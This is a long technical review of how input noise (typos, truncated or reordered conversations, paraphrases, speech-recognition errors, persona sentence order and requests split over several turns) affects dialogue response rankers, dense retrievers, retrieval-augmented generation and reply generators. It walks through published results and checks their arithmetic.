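Showing several suggestions instead of one would recover only some of the true replies that lost first place. On Ubuntu V2, truncation lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 9.8 points, from 89.5 to 79.7. The drop would have been 6.9 points if every true reply that lost first place had fallen only to second and no other true reply had moved, so some fell further than that.

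### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Truncation caused the largest loss on both Ubuntu datasets and tied for the largest on Taskmaster, which doesn't fit well with Poddar and colleagues' view that later turns matter more than early ones. But the researchers don't report how much text truncation removed, so it may have removed more than the 30% of words lost to deletion.

A ranker's score can fall sharply on truncated conversations because the cut removed information that any ranker would need, or because this ranker handles short conversations badly. Training on truncated conversations helps to distinguish the two. On Taskmaster, it raised the score on the truncated test from 76.5% to 85.7%, close to the clean score of 87.8%, so most of the necessary information must still have been there.

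On Ubuntu V2, the same training raised the score only from 69.0% to 72.1%. The early turns of a support chat probably contain details that later turns don't repeat. For example, a user might first explain that the sound stopped working after an upgrade, and end with "tried that, same error". Many different replies would fit that last message on its own.

The same comparison suggests that the reordered Taskmaster conversations still contained the necessary information. A ranker trained on reordered conversations scored 89.1% on the reordered test, higher than the original ranker's score on clean text, so the original ranker was relying on word order it did not need.

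It is unclear why the model relied on word order so much more on Taskmaster than on Ubuntu V2. When adding this noise in training, the researchers swapped random pairs of words from anywhere in the conversation, so a word could move from the customer's turn into the system's. If the test noise works the same way, it could obscure what the customer has already specified and what the system has just asked, which largely determine the next line in a ticket sale.

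The subject of the conversation can't be the whole explanation, because the results differ between the two Ubuntu datasets. Reordering lowered performance by 3.2 points on Ubuntu V2 and 8.8 on Ubuntu DSTC7, while deletion lowered it by 13.2 and 4.4. Poddar and colleagues don't explain this reversal.

### Why typo losses range from 0.2 to 8.7 points

The typos may have been fairly mild. Poddar and colleagues selected 30% of the words and applied character errors at a "noise level" of 0.1. If that means each character in a selected word had a 10% chance of changing, about 59% of the selected five-letter words would have stayed intact (0.9⁵), and only about 12% of all five-letter words would have contained an error.

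The number of candidates probably matters too. Ubuntu V2 has 9 wrong replies per conversation and Ubuntu DSTC7 has 99, so a small shift in the conversation's vector is more likely to make a wrong reply rank above the right one in DSTC7.

To estimate how much the number of candidates could matter, suppose that the true reply beats each wrong reply with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Ubuntu DSTC7 has 99 wrong replies, so Recall@1 is $q^{99}$. The clean score of 56.7% then implies a *q* of 0.9943, and the score of 48.0% with typos implies 0.9926. With only 9 wrong replies, these values would give scores of about 95% and 93.5%. The loss would be about 1.5 points instead of 8.7, close to the 2.0 points lost on Ubuntu V2.

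The assumption is crude, since the clean score on Ubuntu V2 is 82.8% rather than 95%. It also can't explain the results for truncation, where the same calculation predicts a loss of 2.5 points on Ubuntu V2 but the actual loss was 13.8. Still, the calculation suggests that tests with 10 candidates understate how much typos would harm a ranker that searches 100,000 replies.

The Taskmaster results, with 51 candidates, show that the harm from typos doesn't depend only on the number of candidates. Taskmaster's wrong replies are random lines from other parts of the data, and the ranker can probably rule out most of them without relying on any single word. Support chats may contain more rare technical terms that distinguish one reply from another, which would make typos more harmful there. The ranking study doesn't test this explanation, but research on document search does.

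### When a typo hits the word that matters

A dense retriever is a bi-encoder that ranks stored passages, rather than replies, by how well they match a user's question. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, tested a BERT-based retriever on real search questions from Google (Natural Questions) and Bing (MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages).

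The typos were random character edits, slips onto neighbouring keys and common misspellings, at a rate of 20% of words. The researchers varied which words could have typos. For Natural Questions, the table shows how often at least one of the top five passages contained the answer. For MS MARCO, it shows the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten passages.

| Words that received typos | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
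|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 28.1 |
| Any words | 49.5 | 15.1 |
| Any words except stopwords | 40.6 | 11.8 |
| Phrases shared with the right passage | 38.9 | 10.5 |

The shared phrases are usually names or descriptions that identify someone. In a question about who was president of the United States during the First World War, the phrase is "president of the united states". Moving the typos from random words to these phrases raised the loss on Natural Questions from 17.8 to 28.4 points.

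The retriever performed worse the less often a misspelled word had appeared in the training questions. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas suggest that this explains the large losses from misspelled names, because the names in the test questions often differ from those in the training questions. But a rare word also tends to give more information about what the user wants, so misspelling it would hurt performance even if the retriever had learned the word well.

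The researchers compared keeping each misspelled word with deleting it before the search. Deletion worked well for unimportant words, but keeping the misspelled word gave better results for important ones, probably because some of its subword tokens survive. For example, "robustness" is split into "robust" and "ness", while "robustnessd" is split into "robust", "ness" and "d", which preserves both original tokens. An error near the start of the word would be more likely to destroy them.

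### Misspelled searches in 2026

Dense retrievers built on large language models now handle typos better than most older ones, though some do not. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests this by misspelling one keyword per question, as in "who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt", and measuring the relative loss in nDCG@10, a score that rises as relevant passages move up the first ten results.

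On MS MARCO, Contriever, a BERT-style retriever from 2022, lost about 42%. BGE-M3, a larger model of a similar type, lost about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models (Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, whose training focused on questions that require reasoning, lost about 27%.

Synonyms were a bigger problem for the newer general-purpose models. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. Part of that loss may come from garbled questions, because some of the replacements were poor. For example, one changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

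Question length helps explain why a single typo can do more harm in a search than many typos do in a conversation. MS MARCO questions average only six words, so one misspelled keyword can remove much of the useful information. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for paraphrases, which lowered performance by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words. Typos lowered the Ubuntu V2 ranker's performance by only 2%, but its input included a whole conversation and it ranked only ten replies.

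### From a bad search to a bad answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the two stages separately, with keyboard typos in 10% or 25% of the words in each question.

Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did much worse on misspelled questions when they answered from memory. They recovered most of this loss when the researchers gave them the right passages, especially at the 10% typo rate. Typos therefore often do more harm by causing the system to retrieve the wrong passages than by causing the language model to misunderstand the question.

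On Natural Questions, average answer quality rose and fell with retrieval quality, but the link was weaker for individual questions. With one pairing of retriever and language model, the correlation between changes in retrieval quality and changes in answer quality was 0.35 at the 10% typo rate and 0.40 at 25%.

Typos harmed keyword search less than dense retrieval. Keyword search matches individual words, so in "when does the cannes film festival takr place", only "takr" fails to match, and "cannes", "film" and "festival" still count. In a dense retriever, the same typo can shift the vector for the entire question. Keyword search did worse when users added unnecessary information to their questions.

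Average scores can hide how badly a misspelling affects the person who makes it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, misspelled some of the questions in six collections. The average F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 41.8 with no misspelled questions, 38.0 with 20% and 34.4 with 40%. A drop of 3.8 points when one question in five is misspelled means that those questions lost about 19 points on average, scoring about 23 instead of 42. The result at 40% implies nearly the same loss.

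Asking the language model to correct the question before searching made the results worse. With 20% of the questions misspelled, the average fell from 38.0 to 26.9, and even with clean questions it fell from 41.8 to 27.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual but correct wording with something more common. They used 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

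Newer systems often decide when to search and what to search for, which adds opportunities for error. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on questions that require several facts. With QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, misspellings lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% with keyword search and from 59.2% to 45.8% with dense retrieval. Accuracy fell almost as much with keyword search as with dense retrieval, perhaps because QwQ writes its own search queries and can misread the question before either method runs.

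The misspellings were heavy, with "the child of the director" becoming "ght childer ar the directer" in one example. But ordinary rewording by people did similar damage, lowering accuracy with dense retrieval to 43.4%, although people reworded only 100 of the 500 questions. One person reworded a question about which of two films had the director who was born first. QwQ's first two searches were nearly the same as for the original question, but its fourth was for "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", although the question didn't mention Korea. That search found none of the necessary documents.

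The typo tests above changed only the user's question, but the stored texts can be noisy too. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) examines a Qwen3 retriever on collections that contain greetings, timestamps, error logs and other leftovers from chat software.

### Searching with only the latest message

Current chatbots can search with the whole conversation or with only the newest message, which is close to truncation. Handa and Azad (2026) compared the two approaches in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* They split 750 questions into clues, which a simulated user revealed one per message. Ten language models answered the questions using seven retrieval methods.

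With a standard dense retriever, average F1 was 6.0 points lower than for the complete question when the search used all the user's messages, and 9.2 points lower when it used only the latest one. A message such as "that person was born in Ohio" is a poor search query without the earlier message that identifies the person.

The language model still received the entire conversation, so this test probably understates how much deleting the early turns altogether would hurt performance. Searching with only the latest message was also worse for five of the other six methods. The exception was keyword search, which lost 6.5 points with all the messages but only 3.6 with the latest one. Words from earlier messages may have caused it to retrieve the same passages again.

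### Are larger models more robust?

Poddar and colleagues also tested a poly-encoder trained on clean text and concluded that robustness "does not come out-of-the-box for larger models". Their evidence is weak. They say the poly-encoder has about ten times as many parameters, but in the design by Humeau and colleagues it consists of two BERT-sized networks of about 110 million parameters each, plus codes that add fewer than 300,000 parameters even when there are 360 of them. Unless Poddar and colleagues used an unusually large version, their poly-encoder had at most about twice as many parameters as a bi-encoder that uses one network for both conversations and replies.

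They also don't report the poly-encoder's scores on clean conversations, so nobody can calculate how much it lost. Clean scores from the original poly-encoder study are not a usable substitute, because the best BERT-based poly-encoder in that study scored 81.3% on clean Ubuntu V2 conversations, which is lower than the 81.9% the one in the robustness test scored with typos.

On the noisy scores alone, neither design was consistently better. Across the 20 combinations of dataset and noise, the poly-encoder scored higher in 11, lower in 7 and tied in 2. It did better on every kind of noise in Ubuntu V2, which has a million training examples, but never on Ubuntu DSTC7, which has 100,000. The largest gap was for typos on Advising, where the poly-encoder scored 13.1% and the bi-encoder scored 18.3%.

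In a newer study, Li and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. Training can also matter a great deal, even between models of the same size. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever they tested both build on Qwen3 and have 8 billion parameters, but ReasonEmbed lost at least twice as much of its score to typos on MS MARCO.

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models answer more accurately without becoming correspondingly more robust. In their results with dense retrieval, which model lost more depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. When the model wrote its own search queries, misspellings lowered QwQ's score by 13.4 points and that of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, by 10.4. But Llama started from only 20.2%, so it lost about half its score, while QwQ lost less than a quarter. The two models also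 come from different developers and were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

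## Writing a response from the conversation and a set of facts

A generator writes its own reply, whereas a response ranker can only return an existing one, so noise can make a generator misstate a fact or go off topic. Older generators handled shuffled words better than wrong ones. Current language models can often repair a garbled message, but they lose much more accuracy when a user spreads one request over several messages.

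### How the model combines its two inputs

Suppose a user asks "Who directed Titanic?" and the system holds the fact (Titanic, director, James Cameron). The generator that Wang and colleagues describe writes its reply in four steps:

1. A context encoder turns each subword token of the conversation into a vector that also reflects the tokens around it.
2. A knowledge encoder looks up a learned vector for each of the fact's three parts and joins them into one.
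3. A fusion module compares the fact with every token of the conversation and gives more weight to the tokens that match it.
4. A decoder writes the reply one token at a time, using both the conversation and the fused facts.

For a fact with vector $h_k$ and conversation tokens with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$, the third step is:

$$\tilde{h}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, V h_j, \qquad w_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(Q h_k) \cdot (K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

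*Q*, *K* and *V* are learned transformations, and *d* is the length of the vectors. The model runs eight versions of this step in parallel. Each uses the fact to set the weights for averaging vectors from the conversation, so a misspelled "Titanic" can affect the decoder both directly and through the fused fact.

Errors in the stored facts enter the model differently because the knowledge encoder looks up whole entities instead of subword tokens. If a fact names the wrong director, the encoder retrieves an ordinary vector for the wrong person.

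The test data included the relevant facts for each conversation, so the test does not measure retrieval errors that a misspelled film title could cause.

### Eight kinds of noise on film conversations

Wang and colleagues tested a training method called EnCo on DuConv, a set of 29,000 Chinese conversations about films and entertainment. They compared it with two generators trained without EnCo. One builds on BART, which was first trained to reconstruct damaged text. The other builds on HRED, an older recurrent network, and mixes the facts into its state before it writes the first word.

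Six kinds of noise changed the conversation and two changed the facts. For one of the six, ChatGPT rewrote each conversation with misspellings, abbreviations and similar flaws, following examples written by people. The table gives BLEU-1, with the loss in brackets.

| Test input | BART with facts | HRED with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.91 | 34.67 |
| 30% of words deleted | 34.10 (4.81) | 29.89 (4.78) |
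| 30% of words replaced at random | 32.37 (6.54) | 25.44 (9.23) |
| 30% of nouns replaced by synonyms | 33.50 (5.41) | 28.57 (6.10) |
| 30% of earlier messages deleted | 34.03 (4.88) | 30.12 (4.55) |
| Conversation paraphrased | 33.29 (5.62) | 28.86 (5.81) |
| Noise written by ChatGPT | 31.58 (7.33) | 26.78 (7.89) |
| 30% of entities deleted from the facts | 32.91 (6.00) | 29.11 (5.56) |
| 30% of entities in the facts replaced | 31.77 (7.14) | 27.52 (7.15) |

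Replacing words with random ones did more harm than deleting them, especially to HRED. The rest of the conversation may make up for a missing word, but a random word adds false information.

Models given damaged facts scored lower than models trained without facts. BART trained without facts scored 36.54 on clean conversations, 2.4 points below the version with facts. But when 30% of the entities in the facts were missing or wrong, the version with facts scored 3.6 to 4.8 points below the version without them. The same was true of HRED, which scored 32.71 without facts. A generator trained to use facts has no obvious way to ignore them when they are damaged.

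The loss from replaced entities should be interpreted differently from the others, because a generator can lose points for working as intended. If the stored director changes from James Cameron to somebody else, a generator that uses its facts faithfully should name the new person, but the human reply used for scoring still names Cameron.

### What a loss of five BLEU points means

BART's BLEU-1 fell from 38.91 to 34.10, which means that a 20-word reply shared, on average, about one fewer word with the human reply. The missing word could be the director's name, or BART could have written "really" instead of "very". The average would also fall by about this much if one reply in eight lost all its overlap with the human reply and the other seven stayed the same.

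The paraphrase result suggests that part of the drop in scores comes only from the change of wording. The paraphrasing model had learned to keep names intact, so the films and people under discussion should still have been there. Yet paraphrasing lowered BART's scores more than deleting 30% of the earlier messages did. The paraphrases may have lost other information, but a generator may also copy the user's wording, so its replies match the human reply less often when that wording changes.

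HRED's results are harder to interpret. Deleting words lowered its BLEU-1 by 4.78 points but its BLEU-2 by only 0.18, from 19.81 to 19.63. If the scores follow the usual formula, its replies must have shared fewer single words with the human replies but slightly more pairs of adjacent words. Five students rated replies from 200 of the conversations, but Wang and colleagues don't describe those conversations as noisy, so it's unclear whether a reader would have noticed any difference.

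A loss of five BLEU points is still substantial, about twice what BART gained from having the facts. That small gain also shows that BLEU is not very sensitive to the facts, which often determine only a name or a date in the response.

### Harmless edits that changed the reply

Niu and Bansal partly avoided this problem by scoring only technical words. Their generators answered Ubuntu support questions, and one score was an F1 for "activities", verbs such as "install" or "download" that should appear in the reply. They also compared each reply with the same model's reply to the unedited input, by averaging the word vectors in each reply and measuring how similar the averages were (1 means identical).

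They tested two recurrent networks. VHRED is a variant of HRED, and Reranking-RL had extra training to avoid dull replies that would fit any conversation.

| Edit to the conversation | Should the reply change? | VHRED, activity F1 | VHRED, similarity | Reranking-RL, activity F1 | Reranking-RL, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 | – | 5.67 | – |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 0.71 | 5.49 | 0.86 |
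| Stopwords deleted | No | 5.49 | 0.50 | 5.51 | 0.68 |
| Words replaced by paraphrases | No | 5.38 | 0.58 | 5.28 | 0.74 |
| Messages paraphrased by a model | No | 4.25 | 0.40 | 4.47 | 0.55 |
| Grammar errors added | No | 5.60 | 0.58 | 5.33 | 0.74 |
| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 | 0.69 | 5.61 | 0.81 |
| Words replaced by antonyms | Yes | 5.85 | 0.66 | 5.68 | 0.74 |

Both models changed their replies more after a paraphrase than after a negation, whereas a model that understood the conversation would do the reverse. Their replies seem to have depended on how much of the text changed, regardless of the effect on its meaning. The similarity measure somewhat exaggerates this, because adding "not" to a reply barely changes its averaged vector.

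Swapping neighbouring words slightly raised VHRED's average score, but it could still ruin an individual reply. When one user asked how to get back the disk space taken up by another system, VHRED's original reply at least discussed partitions, but after the swaps it answered "I am using ubuntu."

The most extreme result comes from the game in which two chatbots look for the entry their databases share. When every word in their messages was random, including names, the bots still won 82% of games, compared with 94% normally, but needed about 23 turns instead of 16. They could usually win without a conversation because each bot could guess repeatedly and see the other's guesses.

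Using subword tokens instead of whole words made VHRED less sensitive to grammar errors. The errors lowered its activity F1 from 5.99 to 5.86, a drop that was not statistically significant. A wrong ending on a word such as "cakes" leaves the token "cake" intact.

### Robustness or neglect?

Sankar and colleagues made ten kinds of changes to the conversation and measured how much each one raised a model's perplexity. A perplexity of 29 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from 29 equally likely ones. The table compares a recurrent network with a small transformer on everyday conversations (DailyDialog) and on games in which people try to find a shared friend (MutualFriends). All rows after the first show increases in perplexity.

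| Change to the conversation | Everyday, recurrent | Everyday, transformer | Friend game, recurrent | Friend game, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 | 10.60 | 10.63 |
| Only the last message kept | 4.76 | 3.28 | 32.13 | 20.11 |
| First message deleted | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Messages put in random order | 2.54 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Words shuffled within messages | 2.82 | 0.15 | 2.35 | 0.07 |
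| 30% of words deleted | 2.03 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| All nouns deleted | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 1.50 |

As on the persona conversations, a small increase could mean either that the model is robust or that it makes little use of the conversation. For truncation, the friend game helps to distinguish the two. Keeping only the last message lowered the average probability that the transformer gave each correct word by about 10% on everyday conversations and by about two thirds in the friend game. The transformer could evidently use earlier messages when the task required them, so the small drop on everyday conversations may partly mean that the last message was usually enough.

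The models are more likely to be neglecting word order. The transformer hardly reacted to shuffling in any of the four collections, yet deleting all the nouns from everyday conversations raised its perplexity by 2.60. A model that ignores word order can still produce a sensible reply. In one example, a customer looks for a silk coat and the shop assistant points out some handmade ones. The recurrent network continued with "How much is it?" whether the words were in order or shuffled, and a person who saw only the shuffled words might well guess the same reply.

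High sensitivity to message order isn't always desirable. On artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling the messages raised the recurrent network's perplexity from 1.06 to about 42. The network had clearly learned something about order, but it was probably the fixed script of those bookings, which real customers wouldn't follow.

### When speech recognition supplies the wrong words

Speech recognition errors, which replace words instead of rearranging them, did more visible damage. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2020), in *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, tested TransferTransfo, a chatbot built on the first GPT model and trained on written conversations about a range of topics. It could write a reply or choose one from five candidates.

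In one recording, the speech recogniser turned "$110 million" into "hungry and 10 medium". The user was talking about the cost of something, but the chatbot's reply was about whether "she can eat the food".

| User's message | Perplexity | Word overlap with human reply (F1) | Correct reply chosen from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 18.39 | 16.17 | 73.67% |
| Simulated errors, 10% of words | 19.26 | 15.59 | 66.59% |
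| Simulated errors, 30% of words | 20.46 | 14.89 | 59.96% |

With 30% of the words wrong, the model lost 13.7 points when choosing a reply but only 1.3 when writing one. The word-overlap score for written replies was already too low to fall much, so the smaller drop doesn't show that writing is more robust.

Results were similar with real recordings of people reading 40 of the conversations aloud. The share of correct choices fell from 76.3% to 65.6%, and F1 fell from 15.5 to 14.5. Removing only the punctuation from the larger written test set lowered the share of correct choices by 4 points.

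Although the study's title mentions errors in the dialogue history, the model received only the user's latest message during testing. With the earlier turns, it might have recovered some of the lost meaning. Annotators rated its replies to the recordings 3.2 and 3.6 out of 5 on two test sets, but they didn't rate any replies to clean text, so the drop in human ratings is unknown.

### Changed instructions for current language models

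In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on open-ended writing tasks after changing what the user asked for. For example, they changed "no commas" to "no semicolons" and a request for exactly two answers to a request for four, and updated the automatic checks to match. Scores fell by 2.85% on average and by about 4% for Llama models. Because the changes altered the requests themselves, these figures don't measure the effect of typos.

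A drop on this test could mean that a model has memorised the original tasks, or that the new ones are harder. Asked for four names that people call God, Llama-3.1-8B gave Jehovah and Allah and then repeated Yahweh over and over.

Kodavali and Singh tested typos only on multiple-choice questions. With typos in half the words, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 68.7% to 58.1% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 76.9% to 70.1% for the larger Phi-4. They also describe two small Gemma models as robust because their scores on a harder set rose above the clean baseline. One rose from 7.4% to 22.2%, but most of those questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and the clean score probably reflects a fault in how the test was run.

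Noisy wording can degrade stronger models too. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance as open-weight models when individual words in the prompt changed. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm.

### When a request arrives in pieces

Users also leave details out and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Fifteen language models averaged 90% when they received the whole request at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces, even though they eventually had the same information.

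Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their first attempt. One task asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting rate is given will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of the 20 he makes each hour melt, leaving 12.

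*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found that newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, lost 22.4. Grok scored highest on complete requests but lost more points than Luna.

To find out how much of the damage came from the models' own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced them all with "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but on tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose most, by 22.3 points, when models had to call software functions. They fell by 13.3 points when models wrote code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are worth keeping.

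Blanking a single reply was enough to improve the result in 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly. Some of this is luck, since each conversation got about six attempts and the models sometimes gave different answers when rerun. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, blanking one reply still raised the score by 8.5 points more than regenerating the later replies without an edit.

In *MT-OSC* (2026), adding one or two irrelevant turns that diverted the conversation lowered the scores of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, by about 8%.

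### How much of the conversation do current models need?

Real chats depend less on their history than these split requests do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, redo the chatbot's replies in recorded conversations with parts of the history removed, and GPT-5 judged the results. Keeping only the previous exchange often gave replies as good as those written from the full history, and replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often gave better ones. Removing the whole history clearly made replies worse.

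The models used the history but seldom needed all of it. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own. A small drop in performance after truncation is therefore weak evidence that a model either copes well with missing history or ignores history, unless the test includes messages that depend on what was cut.

The models sometimes wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. A language model acting as annotator found this in about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. When one user asked for code that used a different method, a model kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

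Such errors have more time to spread in long tasks. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, track things such as warehouse stock over 100 turns. A user might report a delivery of 40 crates and then ask how many the warehouse now holds. When the models received the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions were no harder. Accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher when a separate program supplied a correct summary of the stock. A real system would have to produce that summary itself, so the gain is an upper limit.

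The models' explanations contradicted themselves only a little more often as accuracy fell sharply, so a user who didn't already know the stock level would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

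## Writing a response from a persona description

A persona lists facts about a character in no particular order. Shuffling its sentences still changes a chatbot's individual replies, though it barely changes average scores. Adding or removing sentences has a clearer effect, because current language models tend to mention whatever the persona contains, even when the user is talking about something else.

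### How the persona enters the input

Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, describe a common way to give a chatbot its persona. They join everything into one sequence: usually four to six persona sentences, then the last three to five messages, then the reply, which the model writes token by token. Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors:

$$x_i = w_i + s_i + p_i$$

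Here $w_i$ represents the token, $s_i$ marks it as part of the persona or of one speaker's messages, and $p_i$ represents its position in the sequence.

Suppose the persona consists of "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Swapping the two sentences changes the position vectors of their words. It also changes the information available to each word, because a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 computes a token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. If the vegetarian sentence comes first, the vector for "swimming" can include information about the character's diet, but the vector for "vegetarian" can't include anything about swimming. Swapping the sentences reverses this. The reply comes after both sentences, so the model can use both in either order, but their vectors will differ and it may choose different words.

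Wolf and colleagues suggest using the same position vectors for every persona sentence. This would remove the difference in position, but the first sentence would still affect how a left-to-right model processes the second. BART processes its whole input in both directions before generating a response, so only the position vectors distinguish one persona order from another.

### The best and worst of 120 orders

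Chen and colleagues measured how the order of persona sentences affects replies, using Persona-Chat, a set of persona conversations collected by Zhang and colleagues. They trained small versions of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and BART (139 million) to write the next reply from five persona sentences and the conversation. For each test item, they tried all 120 orders of the five sentences, scored the replies against the human one, and kept the highest and lowest scores.

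| Score | GPT-2, best order | GPT-2, worst order | GPT-2, relative drop | BART, best order | BART, worst order | BART, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 16.79 | 11.85 | 29.4% | 28.17 | 4.73 | 83.2% |
| BLEU-2 | 9.25 | 5.83 | 37% | 18.29 | 1.99 | 89% |
| ROUGE | 18.44 | 11.79 | 36% | 31.07 | 4.37 | 86% |
| CIDEr | 17.56 | 5.51 | 69% | 46.53 | 1.34 | 97% |

Chen and colleagues quote the BLEU-1 drops of 29.4% and 83.2%, which are the smallest in the table. But no developer would see losses like these in practice. Finding the best or worst order for a conversation requires the human reply, which doesn't exist when a chatbot is talking to a real user. Scoring 4.73 would also require choosing the worst order in every conversation, and a random order has only a 1 in 120 chance of being the worst.

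Over 100 random shufflings of the whole test set, GPT-2 averaged 14.78 with a variance of 0.00193, and BART averaged 15.01 with a variance of 0.01123. The standard deviations are about 0.04 and 0.11 points, so a developer who assembles personas in a random order can expect almost the same average score every time.

With the personas in their original order, GPT-2 scored 13.95 and BART 14.19, each about 0.8 points below its average for random orders. For GPT-2, that gap is about 19 standard deviations. This is unexpected because the models were presumably trained on personas in the original order, so they should do at least as well with it. Some other setting probably differed between the two tests, so their scores aren't safe to compare.

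### How much could be chance

Part of the gap between best and worst may be due to chance, because the models picked each word at random from a list of the most likely words. The list held 50 words, or fewer if fewer were enough to account for 90% of the probability.

Rolling a die shows how strong this effect can be. One roll for each of 1,000 conversations gives an average of about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across repeats of the exercise. Rolling 120 times for each conversation and keeping the highest and lowest rolls gives an average of 6 for the highest and 1 for the lowest, a drop of 83%, even though the rolls differ only by chance.

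A similar calculation reproduces BART's results fairly well. If the BLEU-1 of a single reply follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the best of 120 replies will average about 12 points above the mean and the worst about 12 below it, close to the published gap of 23.4 points. Yet the average over the roughly 7,500 replies in the Persona-Chat test set would have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 points.

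The arithmetic can't show whether the variation comes from order or from chance. Writing 120 replies with the persona in the same order each time would show how much of the gap is due to chance, but Chen and colleagues report no such control.

Indirect evidence suggests that order matters for GPT-2. After training designed to make the model insensitive to order, the gap between its best and worst scores shrank from 4.94 points to 0.70. That training shouldn't remove the randomness in how the model picks words, so chance probably explains little of the original gap. BART's gap shrank only from 23.44 points to 20.64, so either most of its gap was due to chance or the training didn't work well on BART.

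The difference between the models is puzzling because they used the same settings for choosing words, so chance alone should have produced gaps of similar size. The way the test handled random numbers may explain it. Chen and colleagues fixed the starting point of the random number generator. If the program returned to that point before each order, a model unaffected by order would write the same reply 120 times. Otherwise, even that model's replies would differ. It is unclear from the published description which happened for each model.

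### The probability of each word

Chen and colleagues have other evidence of an order effect, which doesn't depend on random word choice. They gave BART the same persona in two different orders and compared its internal results for each word of one fixed reply, "great and how was your day?" Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, taken in both directions. One common form adds the two directions:

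$$D(P, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} + \sum_w Q(w) \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

*P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for the possible next words *w* under the two orders. The result is 0 if order makes no difference. The published distances were 0.185 for "great", 0.105 for "and", 0.312 for "how", 0.289 for "was", 0.124 for "your" and 0.304 for "day". For comparison, the formula gives 0.27 for a choice between two words whose probabilities change from 50% each to 75% and 25%.

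These differences are large enough to change which word BART picks, so order has some effect on BART too. But one reply tested with two orders isn't enough to tell how much of the 83.2% order accounts for. The example also has little to do with the character, since almost anyone could ask "how was your day?"

### Does order affect consistency?

A user probably won't mind if a vegetarian character talks about swimming one day and music the next, but will notice if it says it eats steak. Chen and colleagues say the order of persona sentences affects both the quality and the consistency of replies, and give an example in which a different order leads to an inconsistent reply. However, all four scores in their comparison of best and worst orders measure word overlap with the human reply. They report the C score, which measures consistency with the persona, only for the original order, where BART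 scored 0.443. The study therefore doesn't establish how often reordering a persona makes a chatbot contradict it.

In *Position Matters! Empirical Study of Order Effect in Knowledge-grounded Dialogue*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots based on GPT and GPT-2 with the TransferTransfo method, then shuffled the persona sentences 50 times. They used a checker trained on the sentence pairs from Welleck and colleagues to measure how strongly each reply entailed the persona sentence in each position.

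GPT's replies most often reflected the last persona sentence, while GPT-2's reflected the earlier ones more. The entailment scores for the most-used and least-used positions differed by 0.035 to 0.052 for GPT and by 0.062 to 0.085 for GPT-2, depending on the training method and the number of persona sentences. Moving "I like swimming" to the end of a persona would make GPT somewhat more likely to mention swimming and would tend to make GPT-2 less likely to.

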